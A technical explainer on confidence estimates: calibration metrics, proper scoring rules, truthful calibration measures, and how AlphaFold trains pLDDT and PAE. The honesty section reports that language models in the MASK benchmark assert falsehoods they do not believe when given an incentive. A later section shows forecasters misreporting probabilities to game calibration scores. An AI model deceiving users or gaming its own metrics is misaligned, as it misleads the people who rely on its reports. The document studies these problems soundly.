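# Confidence estimates trained on outcomes, and whether they count as honest self-reports

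## What a confidence estimate is, and what calibration and honesty mean

A confidence estimate is a number or range that a predictive system outputs with a prediction to indicate how far a user can rely on it. For example, DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its amino acid sequence. It also gives each amino acid (or "residue") a score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT, which estimates how well the local structure would match an experiment. The public database of AlphaFold structures shows these scores as colours, which *Fold or flop* lists as dark blue for 90 and above, cyan for 70 to 90, yellow for 50 to 70 and orange for anything lower. According to *pLDDT*, a teaching page from the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), a score above 90 typically goes with an accurate backbone and side chains, while a score above 70 usually means a correct backbone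 with some side chains out of place.

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues, 2021) compares AlphaFold's prediction for one protein chain with the structure that experimenters had deposited in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of such structures. AlphaFold predicted the compact, globular part of the chain correctly. It got a long extended stretch wrong, apart from some of the local coils and strands, but gave that stretch low pLDDT scores. A biologist could have used those scores to decide which part to discard. This is only an illustration, and finding out whether low scores go with errors in general requires checking many predictions and counting how often they do.

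Some weather models and language models also produce estimates of this kind. In each case, the system makes a prediction and estimates its reliability. People can later check the prediction by solving the structure in a laboratory, observing the day's weather, or checking the answer. Developers can therefore fit the system to past cases with known outcomes, instead of teaching it to copy the way people talk about being sure. Estimates learned this way are "outcome-trained".

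Confidence estimates take different forms. AlphaFold gives a score. A learned weather model can give dozens of forecasts of the same event (an "ensemble"), and the variation among them serves as the estimate of error. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained language models to estimate the probability that they will answer a given question correctly, called P(IK) for "I know".

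How to check a confidence estimate depends on its form. If P(IK) is 0.7 for each of a thousand questions, the model should answer about 700 of them correctly. A pLDDT of 70 is a forecast of a score, not a 70% chance of being right, so residues given 70 should score about 70 on average once someone measures the real structure. For a range taken from a weather ensemble, the check is coverage, which is how often the true value falls inside the range. Probabilities are the easiest of the three to work through, and the same ideas apply to the other two.

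### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, a survey of the theory, explain it with rain: on the days when a calibrated predictor gives a 60% chance of rain, it rains 60% of the time. In symbols, let p(x) be the probability the system gives on input x, and let y be 1 if the event happens (or the answer is right) and 0 if not. The system is perfectly calibrated if, for every value v that it ever outputs,

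E[y | p(x) = v] = v

which is to say that among all the inputs that receive the value v, the average outcome is v.

In practice, few predictions have exactly the same value, so evaluators sort them into bins and compare each bin's average confidence with the fraction of its answers that were correct. Here are 200 invented answers from a question-answering system. For simplicity, every answer in a bin has the same confidence.

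| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 10 points too low |
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 50% | none |
| 70% | 60 | 39 | 65% | 5 points too high |
| 90% | 80 | 64 | 80% | 10 points too high |

A reliability diagram plots the first column on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) credits the diagram to Murphy and Winkler, in 1977. Perfectly calibrated estimates fall on the diagonal. The 30% bin lies above it because those answers were right more often than their stated confidence, which is underconfidence. The 70% and 90% bins lie below it because those answers were right less often than their stated confidence, which is overconfidence.

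Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the diagram as the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each bin: (20 × 10 + 40 × 0 + 60 × 5 + 80 × 10) / 200 = 6.5 percentage points, usually written 0.065. ECE uses the absolute size of each gap. Comparing only the average confidence (70%) with the overall accuracy (65.5%) would give 4.5 points, because the underconfident bin would cancel some of the overconfidence in the others.

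ECE is popular but can mislead, because a tiny change in a system's estimates can change it greatly. Gopalan and Hu give an example with two equally common kinds of question, where a system always gets the first kind wrong and the second kind right. If the system gives 50% confidence to every answer, its ECE is zero. If it instead gives 49.9% for the first kind and 50.1% for the second, nobody would act differently, but the ECE jumps to 0.499, because each value is now compared only with the system's accuracy on that kind of question and is almost 50 points off. Binning hides the jump unless a bin boundary falls at 50%.

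Researchers also bin predictions differently. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions in each, while Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, use twenty bins of equal width and square the gaps before averaging. For the table above, taking the square root of the average squared gap gives about 7.6 points instead of 6.5. An ECE therefore means little unless the reader knows how it was calculated, and comparing figures from two papers is risky. The preferred term in the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) is "estimated" calibration error, because the reported value is computed from a finite sample.

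Discrimination is a different property. It is how well a confidence estimate ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random confidence values score 0.5 on average, and perfect ranking scores 1. The AUROC for the table is about 0.67.

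A system can have good discrimination without good calibration, and the reverse. If it attaches 99% to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one, it discriminates perfectly, but if half its answers are wrong, its calibration is very poor. The opposite case matters more here. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, describe a model that always gives a confidence of 0.7 and is correct 70% of the time. A table of 200 of its answers would have one row: 200 answers, 140 correct, observed frequency 70%, gap zero. Its ECE is zero, which is better than that of the system in the table above. But its AUROC is 0.5, because it gives right and wrong answers the same confidence, so a user can't tell from the estimates which 60 answers are wrong.

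Gopalan and Hu argue that calibration lets people use a forecast without correcting it first. Suppose carrying an umbrella on a dry day counts as a loss of 0.1, and getting caught in the rain without one counts as a loss of 0.9. It then makes sense to carry the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. If the forecast is calibrated, following that rule is the best anyone can do with the forecast alone, even if a better forecaster could have given more information. If it isn't calibrated, the rule may be wrong, and users would have to work out their own correction. A calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecast of 30% every day is calibrated, but anyone following the rule would carry the umbrella every day. Proper scoring rules, formulas whose expected score is best when a forecaster reports the probability it actually holds, penalise both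 miscalibration and lack of information.

When a confidence signal discriminates weakly between correct and incorrect answers, using it to filter out errors can also remove many correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a language model that is wrong 25% of the time and has a well-calibrated confidence signal with an AUROC of 0.71, which the paper describes as consistent with the average in the literature. To reduce its error rate to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers, the model has to withhold 52% of its correct answers.

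Accuracy is also distinct from the quality of confidence estimates. Of the fifteen models in *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave the most right answers, 82.7%, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best confidence estimates. A human tester who got 70.5% right would have placed in the top three on confidence. The benchmark ranks by Brier score, the average squared difference between stated probability and outcome. This score combines calibration with discrimination, so the ranking doesn't measure calibration alone.

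### Calibrated on which inputs

The single "70%" row can also hide opposite errors on different kinds of questions. Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions, half on history and half on chemistry, and attaches 70% to all of them. It gets 450 of the 500 history questions right and 250 of the 500 chemistry questions. That makes 700 out of 1,000, so the system is perfectly calibrated over the whole batch. But it is underconfident by 20 points on history and overconfident by 20 points on chemistry. A reliability diagram drawn on the whole batch won't show these errors, because they cancel in the total.

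On chemistry questions, this system reports 70% confidence but is right only half the time. If 800 of the next 1,000 questions are on chemistry, its overall accuracy falls to 58%, and it is miscalibrated on the whole batch even though nothing inside it has changed. Matta and colleagues make the general point that calibration is a property of a confidence function paired with a distribution of inputs, never of the function alone. A claim that a system is calibrated therefore needs to specify the inputs and their mix.

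Gopalan and Hu imagine a predictor of disease risk that is calibrated over the general population but miscalibrated for patients with a certain medical history, who are too few to noticeably affect overall calibration. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, describe a lender that gives every member of a disadvantaged group the group's average chance of repaying. The lender is calibrated on that group but turns down the members who would have repaid. Their remedy, multicalibration, requires calibration within every subgroup in a large, overlapping collection.

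The subgroups worth checking for calibration are the ones a person or program could identify beforehand from the input itself, such as questions on a particular topic. Matta and colleagues prove their point about distributions with an extreme subgroup, the answers the model got wrong, on which any confidence above zero is too high. The proof is valid, but checking calibration on that subgroup would be unfair to any forecaster. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues explain why with an example. An algorithm forecasts ten winter days a year ahead, giving an 80% chance of rain each day in one city and 20% in another. It then rains on eight of the days in the first city and two in the second. The mayor of the first city complains that her two sunny days were given a higher chance of rain than the other city's sunny days, though they were just as sunny. But nobody could have picked out those two days in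 advance.

The problem is harder to detect with out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike those on which developers trained the system and checked its calibration. In the chemistry example, someone could have found the problem by splitting the old results by topic. If the check had included no chemistry, there would be no observed frequency to compare with the "70%". The estimate might still be good, but a check on history questions gives no assurance of that. Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) on trivia questions and tested it on arithmetic and code, where it still separated right from wrong to some extent but tended to be poorly calibrated. Being out-of-distribution is a matter of degree and depends on the particular training set and check, so the same question may be routine for one system and out-of-distribution for another.

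### Truth and honesty

Everything so far compares a system's output with the world. Honesty, in the usual working sense, compares it with something else. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, define three properties of an AI system:

- it is truthful if whatever it states is true;
- it is honest if whatever it states, it believes;
- it is undeluded if whatever it believes is true.

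Someone who sincerely calls a plane a bird is honest but mistaken. If they thought it was a bird but said "plane" to mislead, they would be dishonest, even though the statement was true.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, measured honesty separately from accuracy. They asked a language model about a fact several times in a neutral way and took a consistent answer as its belief. Then they gave the model a reason to assert something false, such as a request to write publicity material. They scored honesty by comparing what the model asserted with its belief, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the facts. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to score higher on accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.87) and lower on honesty (−0.60). Even if one doubts that a consistent answer shows belief, the two scores clearly measure different things.

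If a system gives each answer in a batch 90% confidence and 90% of them turn out right, its estimates agree with the facts. Whether they also agree with what the system believes is a separate question, and answering it requires some measure of belief besides the number itself. Evans and colleagues, writing when GPT-3 was the leading example, thought it unclear what beliefs, if any, such systems had. They also limited their definitions to systems that make statements in ordinary language on many topics, which excludes AlphaFold and weather models.

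Researchers disagree about whether calibration is part of honesty. Evans and colleagues list good calibration among the marks of a "broadly truthful" system and reserve "honesty" for a match between what a system says and what it believes. Kadavath and colleagues use "honesty" as a broad term that includes calibration, truthfulness and self-knowledge. The question is whether a confidence estimate that a system learned from outcomes, and that matches outcomes well, counts as an honest self-report, and if so, how narrow a kind of honesty that is.

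## Why scoring against outcomes rewards stating one's best probability

To train a confidence estimate on outcomes, developers choose a formula that turns each report and its outcome into a penalty, then adjust the system to minimize the average penalty. What the system learns to report depends on the formula. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right, and the penalty is the distance between the report and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Reporting 0.7 gives a penalty of 0.3 if the answer is right and 0.7 if it is wrong, which averages 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Reporting 1 gives a penalty of 0 if the answer is right and 1 if it is wrong, which averages only 0.30. This formula would train a system to report certainty about every answer that was more likely than not to be right.

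### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

The Brier score squares the distance. Let p be the probability that an event happens and r the reported probability. The penalty is (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it doesn't, so the expected loss is

L(r) = p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r²

The slope of this curve is 2(r − p). It is negative when r is below p and positive when r is above p, so the loss is smallest at r = p. Multiplying out the squares gives a more useful form:

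L(r) = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The first part comes from the uncertainty of the event, so it stays the same whatever the forecaster reports. The second part is the penalty for reporting something other than p. For the answer with a 70% chance of being right, the average total penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.7, 0.25 for reporting 0.5 or 0.9, and 0.30 for reporting 1.

The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule. It is also strictly proper, meaning that every false report has a higher expected loss than the true one, whereas a merely proper rule allows ties. Foster and Hart (2026) point out in *Proper Calibeating* that every decision based on a forecast produces a proper scoring rule. In the earlier umbrella example, with its 10% threshold, a person's loss from following the forecast is itself a score for the forecaster, and a false forecast can't lower it on average. But this rule isn't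 strictly proper, because forecasts of 30% and 90% lead to the same action and therefore the same loss. For quantities such as temperature, weather forecasters use a proper rule called the continuous ranked probability score.

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. Its penalty is −ln r if the event happens and −ln(1 − r) if it doesn't, so the expected loss is

L(r) = −p ln r − (1 − p) ln(1 − r)

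The slope of the expected logarithmic loss is (r − p) / (r(1 − r)), which has the same sign as r − p, so the minimum is again at r = p. The logarithmic score penalizes overconfident reports more heavily than the Brier score does. With p = 0.7, moving the report from 0.7 to 0.99 raises the expected Brier loss from 0.21 to 0.29 and the expected logarithmic loss from 0.61 to 1.39. A report of 1 has an infinite expected logarithmic loss unless the event is certain. For that reason, Foster and Hart leave the logarithmic score out of their theorems, which cover only bounded rules.

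Many neural networks learn from the logarithmic score under another name. A confidence head is a small output layer that gives a number r between 0 and 1. To train one, developers can collect questions that the system has already answered and label each with y = 1 if the answer was right and y = 0 if it was wrong. They then minimise the average of

−y ln r − (1 − y) ln(1 − r)

which is called cross-entropy. When y is 1 the second term disappears, and when y is 0 the first does, so what remains each time is the logarithmic score.

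Labels of 0 and 1 are enough to train the head to report probabilities. If the head gives the same r to 100 questions and the system got 70 of them right, the average loss is −0.7 ln r − 0.3 ln(1 − r), which is smallest at r = 0.7. Here p = 0.7 is a frequency in the training data. The algebra would be the same if p were a human forecaster's personal belief, so the derivation doesn't settle whether the network's report is honest.

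### Calibration, resolution and uncertainty

Proper scores reward more than calibration. Foster and Hart (2023), in *Calibeating*, imagine a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each rainy day and 0% before each dry one, while another says 50% every day. Both are calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has 0.25. A forecaster who said 75% before rainy days and 25% before dry ones would be miscalibrated but would score 0.0625, which is better than the 50% forecaster's score.

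The Brier score splits exactly into terms that account for these differences. Group the predictions by the value reported. Then

Brier score = calibration term − resolution + uncertainty

The calibration term is the average squared gap between the report and the observed frequency in its group. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's observed frequency and the overall frequency, so it is high when the reports sort events into groups with very different frequencies. Uncertainty is f(1 − f), where f is the overall frequency, so it depends only on the events. Some writers, including Foster and Hart, subtract resolution from uncertainty to get a "refinement" score, which is the average variance of outcomes within a group.

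The 200 invented answers used earlier to illustrate calibration work as an example. The system got 131 of them right, or 65.5%.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Observed frequency | Squared gap from stated confidence | Squared gap from 65.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20 | 40% | 0.010 | 0.065 |
| 50% | 40 | 50% | 0 | 0.024 |
| 70% | 60 | 65% | 0.003 | 0.000 |
| 90% | 80 | 80% | 0.010 | 0.021 |
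| Weighted average | 200 | 65.5% | 0.006 | 0.020 |

Uncertainty is 0.655 × 0.345 = 0.226, so the Brier score is 0.006 − 0.020 + 0.226 = 0.212. If the system had assigned 65.5% confidence to every answer, it would have had perfect calibration but zero resolution, and a worse Brier score of 0.226. If it had kept its four groups and replaced each stated confidence with that group's observed frequency, it would have scored 0.206.

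The uncertainty term is also a reason to compare Brier scores only on the same questions. The earlier model that always gives 70% and is right 70% of the time scores 0.21, slightly better than the system in the table, although its resolution is zero. Its advantage comes entirely from its questions, which have an uncertainty of 0.21, compared with 0.226 for the system's questions.

### What the result leaves open

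The derivation treats p as known and lets r take any value. But a network has to estimate p from examples, and its design limits which values of r it can report.

In the earlier example of history and chemistry questions, a confidence head that can't distinguish the subjects scores best by reporting the average success rate across its training mix, which is wrong for both subjects.

Limited capacity can also leave a head miscalibrated on its own training data. Suppose the head's only input is how common a topic is, graded 0, 1 or 2, and its reports have to lie on a straight line. The system gets 20% of questions right at grade 0, 20% at grade 1 and 80% at grade 2, with equally many questions in each grade. The line with the lowest Brier score gives 10%, 40% and 70%. None of these matches the system's accuracy at that grade, even though the scoring rule is strictly proper and training has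 found the minimum.

Too much flexibility with too little data causes the opposite problem. A head that can memorise its training questions can treat each one as its own group. The frequency of right answers in a group of one is either 0 or 1, so cross-entropy pushes the reports towards 0 and 1, and the head may then be badly overconfident on new questions. On inputs unlike anything in training, the report depends on how the network happens to generalise.

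### Why rewarding calibration itself is different

Users want calibrated estimates, but scoring calibration directly can reward a forecaster for reporting a probability it knows to be false. Suppose we measure calibration error by grouping forecasts by the value reported, adding up report minus outcome within each group, and summing the absolute totals. A forecaster says 50% and the event happens. It knows the next event is impossible, so its true report is 0%. That report would leave the calibration error at 0.5, whereas saying 50% again would reduce it to 0.

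| Second report | Summed calibration error | Total Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (true) | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 |
| 50% (false) | 0 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |

With the false report, the forecaster has said 50% twice and the event has happened once, so the forecasts look perfectly calibrated. The Brier score compares each report with its own outcome, so a second error can't cancel the first.

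*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives a longer version of this example. Events come in blocks of three: a fair coin flip, then something impossible, then something certain. A forecaster who reports the true probabilities says 50%, 0% and 100%. Over 300 events, the 100 coin flips typically land about four away from an even split, so this forecaster's summed calibration error is about 4 by chance. A strategic forecaster can bring it to zero by saying 50% for the impossible event whenever the coin lands heads, and 50% for the certain event whenever it lands tails. But this doubles their total Brier penalty compared with reporting the true probabilities.

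Haghtalab and colleagues call a calibration measure truthful if a forecaster who knows the probabilities minimises the expected penalty by reporting them, whatever they are. ("Truthful" here describes a way of scoring, while the earlier definition for AI systems was about whether their statements are true.) Truthfulness isn't enough, because a measure that gives everyone zero would be truthful. A useful measure must also be complete, meaning that the average penalty for correct forecasts shrinks towards zero as they accumulate, and sound, meaning that the average penalty for systematically wrong forecasts doesn't shrink towards zero. Proper scoring rules are truthful and sound but not complete, since someone who correctly says 50% for every flip of a fair coin has an average Brier score of 0.25 however many flips there are.

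### Truthful measures when outcomes arrive one at a time

In the sequential setting, the forecaster sees each outcome before making the next forecast, which makes the false 50% possible. Haghtalab and colleagues checked the existing calibration measures in this setting, including expected calibration error, and found that a strategic forecaster could get a far lower penalty than a truthful one under every one of them. For smooth calibration error, a common measure, the problem arises for any series of independent events whose probabilities stay clear of 0 and 1, not just for contrived blocks of events.

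Their remedy computes smooth calibration error on a random subset of the forecasts and averages over all possible subsets. A forecaster who says 50% to cancel an earlier error no longer knows whether that error will count. In the two-event example, the true report has an error of 0.5 when the subset includes the first event, which happens half the time, so its average penalty is 0.25. The false report has no error if the subset includes both events or neither, and an error of 0.5 if it includes just one, so its average penalty is also 0.25 and it no longer has an advantage. Haghtalab and colleagues proved that under this measure the truthful forecaster's expected penalty is always within a constant factor of the lowest achievable one. The measure is therefore approximately truthful, and it is also complete and sound.

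Their measure doesn't guarantee much to people who act on the forecasts. Qiao and Zhao (2025) address this problem in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*. They wanted a low calibration error to guarantee that anyone who followed the forecasts would do about as well as with the best single forecast repeated every time. They proved that no measure can combine this guarantee with completeness and even approximate truthfulness for every sequence of events, because some decisions change abruptly at a threshold, as the umbrella decision does at 10%. Exact thresholds matter less if a little random noise perturbs each event's probability, and under that assumption they constructed a measure that is approximately truthful and also protects decision-makers.

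Neither paper settled whether a complete and sound sequential measure could be exactly truthful. In *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction*, Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026) proved that none can be, even when the events are independent. In their simplest example, a run of fair coin flips is followed by an equally long run of certain heads. Suppose there are ten of each and all ten flips land tails, a 1 in 1,024 chance. A truthful forecaster then has ten forecasts of 50% for flips that all landed tails. A forecaster who keeps saying 50% through the certain heads has twenty forecasts of 50% and ten heads, which looks perfectly calibrated. For long enough runs, any measure that distinguishes calibrated records from miscalibrated ones must give the second record a better score if it ignores the order of events. The full proof removes that condition.

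But the forecaster gains only in that rare case. Gokul and colleagues also constructed complete and sound measures under which the ratio of the truthful forecaster's penalty to the lowest achievable penalty approaches 1 almost exponentially fast as the number of forecasts grows. These measures make the incentive to misreport negligible in long sequences.

### Truthful measures when all reports come first

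In the batch setting, the forecaster makes every report before seeing any outcome, and the outcomes are independent. This is closer to how researchers test a trained system on a fixed set of questions. Ordinary expected calibration error isn't truthful here either. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) describes events whose probabilities vary evenly between one third and two thirds. If a forecaster reports each probability exactly, almost every report is unique, so each is compared with a single outcome and the error is at least a third, however many events there are. Saying 50% every time puts all the events in one group, and the error shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. Binning reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a forecaster who spreads reports over many bins has fewer outcomes in each and therefore more chance error.

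Hartline and colleagues found a measure that is exactly truthful in this setting, as well as complete and sound. It works as follows:

1. Pick a cut-off at random between 0 and 1, and divide the reports into those below it and the rest.
2. In each of the two bins, add up report minus outcome and square the total.
3. Add the two squares and divide by T², where T is the number of forecasts.
4. Average the result over all possible cut-offs.

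The usual squared calibration error divides each bin's square by the number of reports in that bin, but this measure omits that division. When reports are true, a bin's expected square is the variance of the sum of its outcomes, which for independent outcomes is the sum of their p(1 − p) terms. Moving reports between bins therefore leaves the total unchanged, so the forecaster can't reduce chance error by grouping events into fewer bins. The expected penalty is a term that is zero for true reports, plus the sum of all the p(1 − p) terms divided by T². It has the same form as the Brier loss derived above, except that the unavoidable part now shrinks as T grows.

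In the two-event example, whether the measure favors true reports depends on when the forecaster makes them. If the forecaster has to report on the coin flip and the impossible event together, before the flip (the batch setting), the true reports of 50% and 0% receive an average penalty of 0.0625, and reporting 50% for both receives 0.125. But if the forecaster can wait for the coin to land heads before making the second report, reporting 0% for the impossible event still leads to a penalty of 0.0625, while reporting 50% leads to none. The measure is exactly truthful only in the batch setting, so it doesn't conflict with the impossibility result of Gokul and colleagues.

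A further difficulty arises when a system chooses the answer it reports confidence in. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows that applying a truthful measure to the confidence in the top answer isn't enough. An answer with a 50% chance of being right adds more chance error than one with a 10% chance, so when there are many possible answers, a system can sometimes look better calibrated by giving a less likely one. Adding a small penalty for wrong answers restores truthfulness.

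Their experiments on image classifiers suggest that this matters in practice. Changing the number of bins from 2,000 to 5 reversed the relation between calibration error and predictive quality under the usual measure, but the overall trend stayed the same under their truthful measures.

### Calibration without knowledge of the process

Forecasters can also become calibrated with no insight into what they are forecasting. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) treats forecasting as a game against Nature, which chooses the outcomes. If the forecaster's rule has no random element, Nature can make it rain whenever the forecast chance of rain is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so every forecast is at least 50 points off. But Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster who randomises can bring the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies as close together as they like in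 the long run, whatever sequence Nature picks. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) describes later versions of the game in which Nature can react to everything the forecaster does except the random draw.

A simple method of this type, called forecast hedging, uses only the record of past forecasts and outcomes. Suppose the forecaster works in steps of 10 points. It has rained on 3 more of the 40% days than the forecasts imply, and on 1 fewer of the 50% days. The forecaster now picks at random, saying 40% with probability 1/4 and 50% with probability 3/4, so that the two past errors, weighted by these probabilities, balance. Rain would tend to worsen the first error and reduce the second, and a dry day would do the reverse. Whether or not it rains, the two effects nearly cancel on average. A suitable pair of neighbouring values always exists, because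 it can't rain less often than a forecast of 0% implies or more often than a forecast of 100% implies. Finer steps make the remaining error smaller.

Calibration therefore can't prove that a forecaster understands the weather. *Calibeating Made Simple* (2026) draws the same conclusion. Foster and Hart recommend testing expertise with the Brier score instead, because it also depends on how well the forecasts separate rainy days from dry ones. No method can guarantee a low Brier score against every sequence, because if rain is a fair coin flip each day, nobody can expect to score below 0.25.

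Under the theorem, calibrated forecasters can still have expertise, and calibration can still be useful. Foster and Hart's method improves a knowledgeable forecaster's calibration while preserving the benefit of the expertise. It replaces each forecast with the frequency of rain on the earlier days that received the same forecast. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least the size of the original calibration term.

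Foster and Vohra's guarantee also depends on feedback after every forecast. A network can't run their procedure if its parameters stay fixed after training and it gets no feedback on its earlier answers. If such a network is calibrated on new questions, continual correction can't be the reason, but it could be calibrated because it always reports its average success rate from training.

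## How AlphaFold estimates its own errors, and how accurate the estimates are

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into three-dimensional shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. Working out one shape by experiment can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that around 100,000 proteins had known structures, out of billions of known sequences. The program it describes, AlphaFold 2, predicts a protein's structure from its sequence and related sequences from other organisms. If two positions tend to change together across those relatives, the amino acids there probably touch in the folded protein. Every two years, a blind contest called CASP tests such programs on structures that experimenters have solved but not yet published. In 2020, AlphaFold 2's median backbone error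 was 0.96 ångströms (Å), compared with 2.8 Å for the next best entry. For scale, a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide.

### Scoring a prediction with lDDT

The local distance difference test (lDDT) scores a predicted protein structure by comparing the distances between its residues with the same distances in the experimental structure. It doesn't require laying one structure over the other and measuring how far each atom is from its true position. With that method, one wrong angle in the middle of a protein can put many atoms far from where they belong, even if each half is perfect. AlphaFold 2 predicts a version of the lDDT score called lDDT-Cα, which represents each residue by a single backbone atom, the alpha carbon (Cα).

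A residue's score measures how well the prediction preserves its distances to all the other residues within 15 Å of it in the experimental structure. The documentation for Neurosnap, a protein software package, gives the four tolerances as 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. Here is an invented residue with four neighbours (a real one would usually have more).

| Neighbour | True distance | Predicted distance | Difference | Within 0.5 Å | Within 1 Å | Within 2 Å | Within 4 Å |
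|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 Å | 5.3 Å | 0.3 Å | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B | 8.0 Å | 8.8 Å | 0.8 Å | no | yes | yes | yes |
| C | 11.0 Å | 12.5 Å | 1.5 Å | no | no | yes | yes |
| D | 14.0 Å | 19.0 Å | 5.0 Å | no | no | no | no |
| Share preserved | | | | 25% | 50% | 75% | 75% |

The residue's lDDT is the average of the four shares, (25 + 50 + 75 + 75) / 4 = 56.25. An error of 0.4 Å in a distance does not lower the score, and an error of 5 Å lowers it as much as an error of 50 Å.

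### How AlphaFold 2 produces pLDDT

AlphaFold 2 works in two stages. The first builds up a table with an entry for every pair of residues, and the second uses that table to place each residue in space. By the end, the network has also computed a list of numbers for each residue, called its final activations. A small extra network, the pLDDT head, reads these activations one residue at a time. Training works as follows:

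1. AlphaFold predicts the structure of a stretch of protein, initially 256 residues long, from the Protein Data Bank (PDB).
2. The training program compares this prediction with the deposited structure and calculates each residue's lDDT-Cα.
3. The pLDDT head assigns a probability to each of 50 score bins: 0 to 2, 2 to 4, and so on up to 100.
4. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the head gave to the bin containing the measured score.

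The invented residue above scored 56.25, so it belongs in the bin from 56 to 58. The penalty is 1.61 if the head gave that bin a probability of 0.2, and 0.69 if it gave 0.5. This penalty is cross-entropy with 50 possible outcomes instead of two, and is still a proper scoring rule.

The pLDDT that users see is the average of the bin midpoints, weighted by their probabilities. If the head gives 50% to the bin centred on 89, 30% to the one centred on 81 and 20% to the one centred on 61, the pLDDT is 44.5 + 24.3 + 12.2 = 81. A residue with all its probability in the bin centred on 81 would have the same pLDDT, although the head's forecast for it is much more precise.

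Each label is computed from the network's latest prediction, so the labels change as the network improves, and the head must keep adjusting to the network's current errors. The training program treats the measured lDDT as a fixed number, so the confidence penalty can't directly push the atoms towards a structure whose score is easier to predict. The penalty still affects the rest of the network through the shared activations, but its weight in the total loss is only 0.01.

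Three quarters of the examples used to train the final version of AlphaFold were structures that an earlier version had predicted. The penalty used to train pLDDT is calculated only on experimental structures with a resolution of 3 Å or better, so pLDDT is trained on outcomes even though much of the structure prediction isn't.

### PAE and the placement of domains

pLDDT is an estimate about each residue's surroundings. For the relation between distant parts of a protein, AlphaFold provides the predicted aligned error (PAE). As DeepMind (2021) explains, this is an estimate, for any two residues x and y, of how far x would be from its true position if one lined up the prediction with the real structure at y. Three backbone atoms in each residue fix its position and the direction it faces. To align on y, one moves the whole predicted structure, without bending it, until these atoms sit on their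 true counterparts. The error at x is then the distance between its predicted and true positions.

The error depends on which residue is used for the alignment. Suppose residues A and B are 30 Å apart, and the prediction is correct except that B is rotated 20 degrees from its true orientation. Aligning on A puts B in the right place, so the error at B is zero. Aligning on B rotates the whole structure by 20 degrees to correct B's orientation, which moves A about 10 Å from its true position. PAE therefore has two values for each pair of residues, one for alignment on each residue.

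PAE is trained much like pLDDT. A single linear layer takes the table entry for a pair of residues and assigns probabilities to 64 error bins, each half an ångström wide except the last, which covers everything above 31 Å. The training label is the error measured in the prediction just made, and PAE is the average of the predicted distribution. Jumper and colleagues added this output after the 2020 contest by training their existing AlphaFold 2 models further.

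PAE is most useful for proteins with several domains, which are compact units that fold separately. Suppose AlphaFold predicts two domains perfectly but gets the angle between them wrong by 30 degrees. A residue 40 Å from the hinge is then about 21 Å from its true position relative to the other domain. Its neighbours have moved with it, so its lDDT is still 100, and a high pLDDT would be correct. Good PAE estimates would be low for pairs of residues within a domain and high for pairs that span the two domains. Biologists usually view PAE as a square plot with the residues along both sides, where the two domains would appear as low-error blocks on the diagonal, with high error elsewhere.

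DeepMind advises against interpreting the relative position of two domains when the PAE between them is consistently high. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues point out that some domains move relative to each other and have no fixed arrangement to predict, so a high PAE doesn't always mean AlphaFold has failed.

pLDDT isn't completely independent of how domains fit together. A residue close to the boundary has neighbours within 15 Å that belong to the other domain, so an uncertain arrangement can lower its score. Proteopedia's *AlphaFold pLDDT and expected distance error* warns against concluding that such residues are disordered within their own domain.

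### From PAE to pTM

AlphaFold also turns the pairwise errors into one score for the whole structure, called pTM. It forecasts the TM-score, an older measure of overall similarity that does require laying one structure over the other. For a chain of N residues, with each residue j a distance d_j from its true position, the TM-score is

TM = (1/N) Σ_j 1 / (1 + (d_j/d₀)²)

for whichever placement gives the highest value. The scale d₀ = 1.24 ∛(N − 15) − 1.8 grows with the length of the chain, so that long and short proteins are comparable. A residue in exactly the right place contributes 1, a residue d₀ away contributes one half, and a very distant residue contributes almost nothing.

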